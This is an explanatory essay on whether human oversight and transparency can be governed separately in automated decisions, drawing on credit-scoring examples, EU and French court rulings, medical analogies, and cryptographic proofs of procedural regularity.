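# Whether human oversight and algorithmic transparency can be separated in governing automated decisions

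## What oversight, transparency and recourse mean in automated decisions

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to produce the score or recommendation that largely settles it. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen applications, welfare offices to check claims, and police forces to estimate whether a suspect will offend again. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, counts fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as well as machine learning. An organisation that builds or supplies such a system is a provider, and one that uses it to make decisions is a deployer. The affected person is the individual the decision is about.

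Law usually offers people affected by automated decisions two protections, human oversight and transparency. Human oversight means that people monitor the system and can intervene in it or override its outputs. Transparency means that information about the system or the decision is available. Whether the two can be governed separately depends a good deal on how each term is defined, and each has several meanings.

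### From data to score to decision

A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on features, which are recorded facts that tend to correlate with repayment, such as income or the share of available credit already in use. A model uses these features to estimate the probability of repayment, and the lender compares the estimate with a threshold. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write the rule as: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse. Here x̃ stands for the feature values on file, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability that someone with those values will repay, and τ for the threshold. The marks over p and x distinguish them from the true probability p, which nobody knows and developers estimate from past cases, and the true feature values x, which may differ from those on file.

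Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and an applicant's file wrongly lists a missed payment. The model returns 0.87 and the bank refuses her. With a correct file, it would have returned 0.93 and the bank would have approved the loan. The model worked as designed, and the fault lay in the record. In another case, the record may be right but the estimate poor, perhaps because the training data included few people like the applicant. Errors remain even when records and estimates are perfect. A lender with a threshold of 0.90 turns away people whose true chance of repaying is 85 per cent, most of whom would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an ethical decision because it determines how many such errors the deployer will accept.

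A model's machine representation is what it encodes about a case between input and output. This includes features, weights, scores and learned internal states, which vary greatly in how easily a person can read them. A points table is at the most readable end of this range. It might add points for years in the current job, deduct points for each missed payment and set a pass mark. Anyone with the table can reproduce the result by hand.

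Neural networks are at the other end. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes models that the financial company Revolut trained on sequences of banking events, by hiding parts of the record and adjusting the network until it could fill them in. The network converts a customer's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A simple linear model can then produce a credit score from the embedding by multiplying and adding, which is as simple as using a points table. But the numbers in the embedding have no labels, and no single number need correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise, such as a missed payment. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that a related design, which combines learned states with conventional features, is in live use for predicting credit default in one market.

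An explanation is an account, for a particular reader, of why a system or decision-maker reached a result. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the result. If the system uses a points table, the calculation itself can be the explanation. For models that nobody can read directly, developers rely on what *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) calls post-hoc techniques, which generate an account of the model's behaviour after the fact. That account may not match the model's calculation.

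### Transparency of what, and to whom

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that any disclosure rule has to settle what to disclose, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. Public argument often overlooks these choices and treats a system as either open or secret. They list things a deployer could disclose, including the training data and its sources, the input variables and their relative influence, the objective, and the source code. For decisions about individuals, most of what could be disclosed falls into five categories.

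| Object of transparency | In a loan refusal | Who mostly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the system | That software scored the application at all | Affected person, public |
| Data used | The applicant's own values on file; the past cases behind the model | Affected person for the former, regulator for the latter |
| General logic | What the model predicts, which features count, where the threshold lies | Overseer, regulator, public |
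| Reasons for one result | That a missed payment took this applicant below the threshold | Affected person, overseer |
| Internal workings | Source code, weights, learned states | Regulator, technical auditor |

A system can have one of these without the others. Some governments keep algorithm registers, which are public lists of the systems their agencies use. A citizen may learn from a register that a welfare office scores claims without learning anything about her own claim. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) warns that registers will not produce accountability until their makers know who the readers are and what they need. Even the full source code may not show why a particular application failed, because the result also depends on the data used at the time.

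The error profile is a valuable item that fits none of the rows well. Cofone and Strandburg use the term for a system's rates of false positives and false negatives, both overall and for significant sub-groups. These rates show how well the system performs but not how it works. They argue that deployers can publish the error profile without exposing trade secrets or helping applicants game the system, which makes it the natural first disclosure to demand.

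What counts as transparency depends on the audience. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was about to adopt, and they define transparency as a relation between a system and a role. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can be used to answer the questions that their rights and duties give them reason to ask. A candidate wants to know why she was rejected, a recruiter wants to know how the scores were produced, and an auditor wants to know whether all candidates were treated equally. One document will rarely be enough for all three. The candidate's question also concerns the whole hiring process, including the criteria, the other candidates and the decisions people made, so explaining the model alone is not enough to answer it.

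Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the person who receives an answer can understand it. It is reasonable to deal first with what information is provided, since clear presentation doesn't help if the information is missing, but this leaves out much of the practical difficulty. Larsson and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of literacy, and warn that a policy that depends on citizens educating themselves about AI can shift the work of scrutiny onto the people with the least power to do it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) adds that explanations of single cases do not expose a bias that runs across thousands of them. Finding such a bias requires access to the decisions in bulk.

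*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) also distinguishes disclosure from explanation. Disclosure lets outsiders see the record itself, whereas an explanation comes from the provider or the agency, which chooses what to include, often with no outside check on its accuracy. The paper's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When parents tried to challenge the system, officials told them that they themselves could not access the algorithm's inputs, so neither the parents nor the staff who dealt with them had the information.

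### Where the human stands

People can have four roles in automated decisions: taking a necessary part in each decision, monitoring decisions with the option to intervene, reconsidering a decision after a complaint, or belonging to an institution that approves or audits the whole system. Lawyers and engineers tend to describe all four as "human involvement" or a human "in the loop", although the roles serve different functions.

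*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loop metaphor with a causal test. A human role is constitutive, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. It is corrective, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. A loan officer whose signature releases every loan is a gate, while a manager who watches decisions go out and can stop one is a switch. Similarly, software that waits for approval has a gate, and software that acts after a short delay unless someone vetoes it has a switch. A well-known scale of automation levels lists these two software arrangements as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux hold that the human's role differs in kind between them, because in the second, inattention lets the decision through.

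On their account, human oversight is corrective. An overseer must be in a position to monitor the process and intervene, and must be prepared to do so well enough to reduce the risks substantially. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise insist that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to designate and train people for it. Having to click "approve" on every file before the process can continue therefore does not by itself make a clerk an overseer. If the clerk formally decides but in practice confirms whatever the system puts forward, the human involvement is nominal. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The EDPS calls human decisions made under this sort of influence "quasi-automation".

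One person may hold both roles, and small organisations may have no alternative. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem because someone whose job is to process cases is badly placed to judge the process from outside. They also ask how far a person's judgment is independent of the machine. A judge who weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case could have formed a view without the score. A clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system in intensive care may have absorbed its way of recognising danger, and will then be checking the system partly against its own criteria.

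Corrective roles also differ in timing. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before the decision takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, someone reads the logs or conducts a weekly audit and adjusts how the system handles later cases. In the anticipatory mode, someone sets limits beforehand and revises them as results come in. None of the three quite describes human review, in which a person reconsiders one decision, usually at the affected person's request, as when a bank employee reopens a refusal because the applicant has complained. Human review happens after the decision has taken effect, but it aims to correct that decision rather than future ones. It also depends on a complaint, and so on what the applicant knows.

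Institutional oversight is the scrutiny of a whole system by an agency, auditor, court or public process. It usually relies on aggregate evidence, such as error rates across groups, and may never involve examining an individual file. An oversight body does not necessarily have any power over the system. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied.

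### Recourse, and "algorithmic recourse"

Recourse is a workable way for an affected person to have a wrong decision corrected or compensated. It requires notice that a decision was made and that software played a part in it, reasons for the decision, a chance to respond to them, someone with authority to change the outcome, and a remedy if the response succeeds. The refused applicant with the false entry on her file needs all of these. She will not learn that a missed payment counted against her unless she is given reasons, and proof that she paid on time will not help if nobody who reviews it can change the decision.

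Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, as quoted in Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). The quoted passage mentions neither notice nor reasons. Contesting a decision means challenging it, with reasons, before someone who can change it. Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for the information a person needs to do this. It should show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to win it. Reasons alone may still not be enough. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an applicant who learns that a bank refused her because her credit history was insufficient and her debts were too high for her income, but who may have no way to test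 whether the refusal was right.

Computer scientists use the phrase "algorithmic recourse" differently, to mean the changes a person could make to get a different output. In a typical case, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have brought an interview. This advice is meant to help with a future decision and assumes the past one was valid, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects it was wrong. Advice also has to concern things a person can change, while a challenge for discrimination may depend on race or age, which she cannot change. Huang and Grote conclude that a single statement of the form "had this been different, the answer would have been yes" cannot be expected to serve both purposes. Advice to build up a better payment record would mislead the applicant with the false entry, because her real record is already better than the entry suggests.

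### Three senses of "separable"

Oversight and transparency are separable in concept if neither is part of the other's meaning, so a system can have either one alone. They are separable in regulation if the law can impose them as distinct duties, perhaps on different parties, as the EU's AI Act does in part, and an organisation can comply with one while breaching the other. They are separable in effect if each alone still protects people by catching errors or getting wrong decisions corrected.

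A legislature could require either human oversight or transparency without the other. The bank might give a reviewer full authority to reverse the refusal but show him only the figure 0.87. Or it might send the applicant everything, including the false entry, but employ nobody with the power to act on her reply. In both cases the false entry would stay on the file, unless the reviewer in the first happened to ask about it. But an auditor who monitors only error rates might rightly halt a failing system without knowing anything about its weights. The question is therefore whether human oversight from a given position and transparency about a given object to a given audience can be separated in concept, in regulation and in effect.

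## The case that overseers need to understand the machine

A person who has no idea how a result came about is in a poor position to tell whether it is wrong. This is the main reason for treating human oversight and transparency as a single problem. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To oversee a system is to catch its wrong outputs in time to prevent or undo the harm.
2. Nobody can catch a wrong output without some ground for doubting it.
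3. Grounds for doubt come from access to how the output arose.
4. An overseer without that access therefore cannot oversee, and human oversight without transparency is a formality.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

### Why the premises are plausible

The claim that oversight exists to catch wrong outputs has support in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which combines psychology, law, philosophy and computer science and treats reducing risk as the main objective. The EDPS likewise calls oversight meaningful only where the person's involvement improves the system's decisions. Even if the person is there for another reason, such as to answer for the result, they still need knowledge. On the accounts of moral responsibility that the paper draws on, people are responsible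 for an outcome only if they could influence it, knew enough about their situation and had control over their own actions. It would therefore be hard to blame a clerk who had no way of knowing that a refusal was wrong.

Overseers need grounds for doubt partly because reversing a mostly accurate model's decisions at random creates, on average, more errors than it corrects. Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who reverses 100 decisions at random will, on average, correct five errors and create 95 new ones. If all errors are equally harmful and the model is right more often than not, a reviewer who cannot tell which decisions are wrong does the least harm by approving everything. Nominal involvement can therefore be a sensible response from a reviewer who is badly equipped for the job. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that automation bias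 is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks.

Overseers also have to defend their overrides. Sterz and colleagues note that someone who must file a report after each reversal may let a doubtful output stand if she expects to have no good explanation for overruling it. The EDPS adds that operators hold back because they fear the system will prove right, and that they defer to it when the data seem too specialised for them. Under these pressures, a reviewer needs more than a vague unease about a file to overrule the system, because she must be able to write down her reason.

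The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the case of the applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment, a reviewer who sees only the score has no reason to question it. If he also learns that a missed payment lowered the score, he knows which entry to check and what proof to ask for. Otherwise he would have to verify everything on file, and he has far too little time for that when the model reads long sequences of banking events. Some faults do not appear in the file at all. If a model has learned to lower the scores of applicants from certain postcodes, every entry may be accurate, and a reviewer can object only if he knows how the postcode affected the score. For reasons like these, the EDPS recommends that systems give operators a clear rationale for each decision so that they can judge whether the logic is sound.

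### Knowledge among the conditions of effective oversight

An overseer needs more than understanding. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, each to the degree the context demands.

- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does a person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object that the organisation ignores by default.
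- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about her decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- Self-control, or agency over her own conduct, means that she can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
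- Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have power, knowledge and self-control, but the oversight is still ineffective.

Transparency directly affects epistemic access but hardly affects the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues chart how sixteen factors usually help or hinder an overseer. In their chart, making a system more understandable, for example through explanations, what-if analyses or log files, contributes only to epistemic access. A reviewer who has a complete account of the refusal but no authority to reverse it can only observe. Attention and motivation depend mostly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the same conditions to the design of oversight work, suggests that satisfying work could make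 good intentions more likely, although designers may not be able to stop people who bring bad ones.

So far this fits the argument, because it makes knowledge necessary without making it sufficient. But fourteen of the sixteen factors in the chart affect epistemic access, including many besides transparency, such as training, expertise in the subject, tiredness and time pressure. Sterz and colleagues say only that transparency and explainability measures are "arguably" one way to improve epistemic access, and they require the overseer to know only enough to achieve her purpose. They establish that an overseer must know something, which is weaker than the claim that she must know how the output arose.

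The conditions may also affect one another. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The result concerns feelings rather than measured knowledge, so it does not show that powerless overseers know less. It does suggest that people may feel uninformed even when given information, if they cannot act on it. According to the paper, how much an overseer needs to know also depends on the purpose of oversight. Designers should prioritize the overseer's knowledge and causal influence when the aim is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, but limited knowledge may matter less when the aim is mainly better performance.

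Gaube and colleagues analyse the knowledge condition by treating monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. They identify three points at which this can fail. The relevant information may be unavailable, the overseer may not notice it, for instance because the interface buries it or there is too little time, or the overseer may notice it and misread it. Transparency makes information available, and it can help with the other two problems if the information is presented well. A bank that sends its reviewers a hundred pages of documentation does little to help them notice or interpret what matters. Gaube and colleagues accordingly write that transparency and explanations "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight, but warn that neither guarantees understanding or reliable intervention. Experiments with explanations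 have tested this warning.

Their list of useful cues matters more to the argument than this caution. It includes outputs that depart from the expected distribution, breaches of the field's rules, conflicts with a valid outside benchmark, and signs that a system is working under conditions unlike those it was trained on. An overseer can act on any of these without knowing how the system reached a particular result. A loan officer who sees refusals double in a week has good reason to stop the system and investigate, even if she cannot explain any of them.

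What an overseer needs to know also depends on her role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight by people who can recalibrate or retrain the system, and compliance oversight by people who enforce legal and contractual duties. Knowledge of the system's inner workings matters most for systemic oversight. In their air traffic control example, engineers log the intermediate steps of a trajectory prediction, such as wind estimates, so that experts can later trace errors. The controller on shift works mainly with predictions, alerts and radar.

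### Two courts that tied the protections together

Courts have accepted versions of the argument, the most detailed in a case about air passengers. An EU directive allows national authorities to screen passenger name records, which are airlines' booking data, for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. A passenger information unit in each member state compares the records with databases and pre-determined criteria, and a match can lead to further examination of the passenger. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading of its terms.

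At paragraph 194 the Court held that the requirement for criteria to be "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It reasoned at paragraph 195, which *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes, that such technology is opaque, so nobody may be able to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. Passengers could then lose their right to an effective judicial remedy. The Court also worried that such systems would defeat the individual review of matches. This reasoning is close to the claim that oversight without transparency is a formality.

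The rest of the scheme shows how the Court expected the protections to work together. Officials must review every match individually by non-automated means (paragraph 203). They must not pass a match on if the review finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe that the processing discriminates (204). The authorities that receive a match may not base an adverse decision on the automated result alone, and if the human review contradicts that result, they must prefer the review (208).

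The passenger's access to information grows as the dispute proceeds. During the administrative procedure, the authorities need not disclose the criteria or the programs, but they must ensure that the passenger understands how these work well enough to decide whether to go to court (210). In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to do the same unless State security is at stake (211). The Court of Justice of the European Union thus treated review and information as parts of one safeguard, although how much information people receive depends on their role and the stage of the dispute.

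Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the ban's exact scope debatable. The wording of paragraph 194 targets systems that alter themselves. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze does not alter its criteria in use, so it might pass the test in paragraph 194. But it can be just as hard to understand, and so still raise the concern in paragraph 195. A points table that adjusted its own weights every night would be easy to understand at any moment, but the ban would cover it if nobody reviewed the changes. The judgment therefore supports the argument from understanding more through its reasoning than through its rule.

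France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, had taken a similar line in 2018. Its decision 2018-765 DC concerned a law that widened the power of public authorities to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. Paragraph 71 required the controller, the body responsible for the processing, to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation. The decision ties explanation to control, since the controller must master the system to explain it. This duty falls on the authority as a whole, so an individual caseworker need not understand the algorithm. The decision leaves open how much the person who reviews a complaint should understand.

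### Doubt from the case file

Neither court had to decide whether an overseer could find grounds for doubt without seeing any of the system's reasoning, but in many cases she can. The reviewer of the loan refusal might phone the applicant, go through her record with her and find the false entry without learning what the model did with it. In another example from Gaube and colleagues, a tool flags possible bleeding in a head scan. The radiologist looks at the same scan, sees none and overrides the output. Her doubt comes from her own reading of the image, and Sterz and colleagues accept that such expertise improves epistemic access.

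It may even help to hide the machine's output from overseers at first. A judge who sees a high risk score before forming a view of the defendant is likely to give more weight to facts that agree with it. Sterz and colleagues describe this anchoring as a threat to epistemic access and discuss a remedy in which overseers see the output only after forming their own view, so that they have an independent opinion to compare it with. If this works, an overseer's grounds for doubting an output can depend on her not seeing it too early, which fits badly with the premise that those grounds come from access to how the output was produced.

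Defenders of the premise can reply that such a person repeats the decision and does not oversee the system. The rules simply let her answer override the machine's. This also undermines the bank's reason for buying the software, which was to spare its staff from reading every file. If reviewers can redo only 50 files out of 1,000, choosing those 50 well requires information about where the system tends to fail. Disagreement also does not show which answer is wrong, since a reviewer who thinks the applicant a good risk may have made a worse estimate than the system did. Sterz and colleagues mention the irony that organisations often bring in such systems to improve on human judgment and then appoint the same fallible humans to supervise them.

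Redoing a case also leaves the cause of the error in place. If the model marks down certain postcodes, a reviewer may overturn one applicant's refusal while the system goes on refusing her neighbours. In paragraph 206 of *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union wanted officials to have objective criteria for two checks. They must verify that a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and that the system's own criteria and databases do not discriminate. An official can often do the first check from the passenger's file and other evidence about her, but cannot tell from any single file whether the system's criteria discriminate.

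But the reply is too strong if it means that a fresh look at the case is never oversight. Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects an erroneous report as a real-time overseer. Baum and Laux propose a causal test of whether a person can prevent or change a decision, which does not depend on how she comes to doubt it. It makes no difference to the applicant with the false entry whether the reviewer found the mistake through an explanation of the score or a telephone call.

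People can also oversee a system without repeating every decision or looking inside the model. Gaube and colleagues describe a hypothetical hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound causes transcription errors that can lower an applicant's score, and the errors are worse for applicants whose first language is not English. The hiring manager has a warning tool that tracks sound quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words. When it raises an alert, she sets the score aside and assesses the applicant herself. She does not need to know how the model weighs an answer, only that it is unreliable when the transcript is bad. But she can work this way partly because others have studied the system. Somebody had to discover the weakness and build the warning, and in the example a technician continues to compare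 scores across groups of applicants.

How much a reviewer can check from the case file alone depends on what the system is judging. If the software is detecting bleeding in the brain, a trained person can look for it in the same image. But no file can show whether someone will repay a loan or commit another offence, because that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer can check a loan applicant's payment history and have errors corrected. If the record is accurate and the applicant still thinks a repayment score of 0.87 is too low, the reviewer would need evidence about the model, such as how many past applicants with that score repaid or which features lowered this applicant's score.

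## The case that oversight and transparency are separate problems

A bank can count how many past borrowers with a score of 0.93 repaid their loans even if nobody there knows how the model produces its scores. If about 93 per cent repaid, the bank has some reason to trust the score. If only 70 per cent did, it has good reason to switch the model off. In both cases the bank is overseeing the model without knowing how it works. The case for governing oversight and transparency separately starts from examples like this one and rests on three independent arguments, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

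### Authority without knowledge of the mechanism

Having the power to change a decision is different from having information about it. A minister can withdraw an automated system without ever having understood it. A bank can let a reviewer reverse refusals by rewriting her job description, but telling her anything useful about the neural network behind them may take months of engineering.

Medicine suggests that oversight can be valuable even when the overseer does not understand how a treatment works, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019, though defenders of the link between oversight and transparency will disagree. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases a record of results justifies the practice. Randomised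 trials, in which chance determines who receives a treatment, can show that a drug works without showing why. A regulator can then use those results to approve the drug for certain conditions, restrict it or withdraw it.

London adds that a persuasive account of a mechanism can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory held that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most presumably had a plausible theory behind them. London therefore wants regulators to confine each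 machine learning system to tasks it has performed accurately in tests, compare it with people doing the same work, and keep checking it in use.

The main difficulty is that a test may measure the wrong thing. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as safer than other patients. Fewer patients with asthma died because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies given normal treatment, which was all its data could show, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different purpose. This is a good reply, but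 somebody has to notice the difference, and reading the model is one way to do so. A trial of the new use would also reveal the danger, though possibly after some patients had come to harm. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the related argument that explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That makes explanations useful in medicine but not necessary for oversight.

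The comparison fits lending less well, because trials show what happened to both treated and untreated patients. A bank with a threshold of 0.90 can check how many borrowers who scored 0.93 repaid. But it refuses everyone who scores 0.87, so it can't tell how many of them would have repaid unless it has records from a time when it lent more freely or approves some of these applicants at random. Good overall results also don't help an applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment.

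The comparison with medicines does not remove the need for information either. A drug regulator depends on trial results, and an overseer who relied on results in the same way would need the system's error profile. London argues that oversight does not require knowing how a system works, which is a narrower claim than saying it does not require transparency.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons are not a record of how she reached it. She may have decided largely in the first few seconds, because the applicant was unshaven, and worked out a justification afterwards without knowing that she was doing so. Banks and courts nevertheless supervise such people through rules, appeals and records of past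 decisions, without requiring access to the mental process behind each decision.

Zerilli and colleagues object in particular to proposals that would open up a system's internal processes for inspection, including draft guidance from the engineers' association IEEE. They would ask of a machine roughly what we ask of an official, which is a short statement of the reasons that decided the matter. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which we make sense of a system's behaviour by treating it as if it acted on beliefs and desires. The refused applicant might be told that the bank wants reliable payers and took the missed payment as a sign that she was not one, which would be much more informative to her than a list of the network's weights.

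Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that opaque machines need not be more transparent because they are already at least as transparent as people. Even if the comparison is right, the conclusion may not follow. One could conclude instead that people should explain themselves better. Machines and people may also call for different treatment even if they are equally opaque, because a bank may apply one faulty model to every applicant in the country, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants who reach his desk. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

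Zerilli and colleagues hold a milder position than this three-line version suggests. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and they accept that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. Their argument counts against requiring overseers to inspect weights and learned states, but it does not justify withholding reasons from the person who was refused.

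### Proof without disclosure

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a system's code, a common demand, is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A machine learning system's code shows how the system was trained but not the rule it learned from its data. Publishing the rule that selects tax returns for audit would help people evade it, and publishing a lender's records would expose private information about its customers. Even after reading the published rule, a taxpayer may still wonder whether she was selected under that rule or by an official with a grudge.

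Kroll and colleagues propose that the deployer prove properties of its decisions without revealing everything behind them. They start with procedural regularity, which means that the deployer applied an announced set of rules consistently in each case. The proof requires two cryptographic tools.

A commitment lets the bank fix its decision rule without showing it to anyone, like sealing it in an envelope. Let f be the rule, written as a program, and r a long random number. The bank computes a short string, c = Commit(f, r), and publishes it. Nobody can work out f from c, and the bank cannot later swap in a different rule, because it cannot find another rule f′ and number r′ that produce the same c.

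A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind checker holds a red ball and a green ball behind her back and either swaps them or leaves them as they are. She then shows them to a man who can see the colours and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give her excellent evidence that the colours differ, but she still does not know which ball is red. Cryptographers have built proofs with the same property for statements about computer programs.

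*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* combines the two tools in audit logs that the public can check. For a lender, a scheme of this kind could run as follows:

1. Before it accepts any applications, the bank commits to its rule f and publishes c.
2. For each applicant i, it logs one commitment to the data it used, xᵢ, and another to the result, yᵢ.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the rule sealed in c, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed result, or yᵢ = f(xᵢ).
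4. The bank gives each applicant the means to open her own two envelopes. She confirms that they hold her data and her result, and her software checks the proof.
5. If a dispute arises, a court can order the bank to open c as well, and the bank cannot produce a more respectable rule in its place.

Every applicant checks her proof against the same c, so each knows that the bank used one rule for all the decisions in the log, although none has seen the rule. Publishing the code would not have assured them of this, because nothing ties published code to the program the bank actually ran.

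Lotteries need one more step, because an agency that draws names with its own secret random number could repeat the draw until a favoured name came up. The agency can rule this out by committing to its number in advance and combining it with another that someone generates in public afterwards, for example by rolling dice. Kroll and colleagues use the US State Department's diversity visa lottery as their worked example of a process that officials could redesign for accountability.

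Other researchers have applied the idea in areas where secrecy is harder to avoid. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies it to surveillance that courts authorise in secret. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done, then prove that their actions are consistent with one another. The system ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal judiciary. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) makes the legal case for the idea, arguing in part that regulators who disclose their algorithmic tools risk teaching people how to get round them.

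The proof does not show that the rule is fair. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. A bank could commit to a rule that refuses everyone from certain postcodes, apply it without exception and prove that it had done so. The same tools can establish some further properties, such as that the rule ignores race, but a rule that never uses race can still use postcodes that track it closely. Cryptography does not determine which properties a bank must prove. Somebody has to make that political and legal choice, and state each property exactly enough for a computer to check.

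The proof also does not show that the data are true. For the applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment, it would confirm only that the bank applied its rule correctly to that record. She could discover the error when she opened the envelope containing her data, but then the disclosure of her file would have helped her, not the proof. The log also covers only the decisions that the bank enters in it, so someone would have to check that staff were not deciding other applications without logging them.

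A proof is information about the system, so the scheme is still a form of transparency in the broad sense. But it allows accountability without publication of the rule, which is the kind of disclosure that deployers resist most. To judge whether the rule is acceptable, a regulator or court still needs either the rule itself or its error rates. Kroll and colleagues present their tools as a way to ensure that evidence exists for later review, and people still have to do that review.

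### Oversight as a licence for flawed systems

Both of these arguments assume that oversight does some good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that the usual kind of oversight helps. By human oversight he means a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular result. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He found little evidence for any of the three approaches and, drawing on a large body of experiments, argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require.

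Green thinks these policies are worse than useless because they make it easier to adopt bad systems. An agency facing complaints that its algorithm is inaccurate or biased can point to the official who has the last word. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, and answered critics by calling the result only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

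Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when they sentence defendants. The court relied on judges' discretion to address its concerns about errors, bias and due process. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because there is no reason to consult a score that may never change a sentence, and a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some sentences.

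Human oversight can also shift blame from a system's makers and buyers to the people who use it. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigation. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

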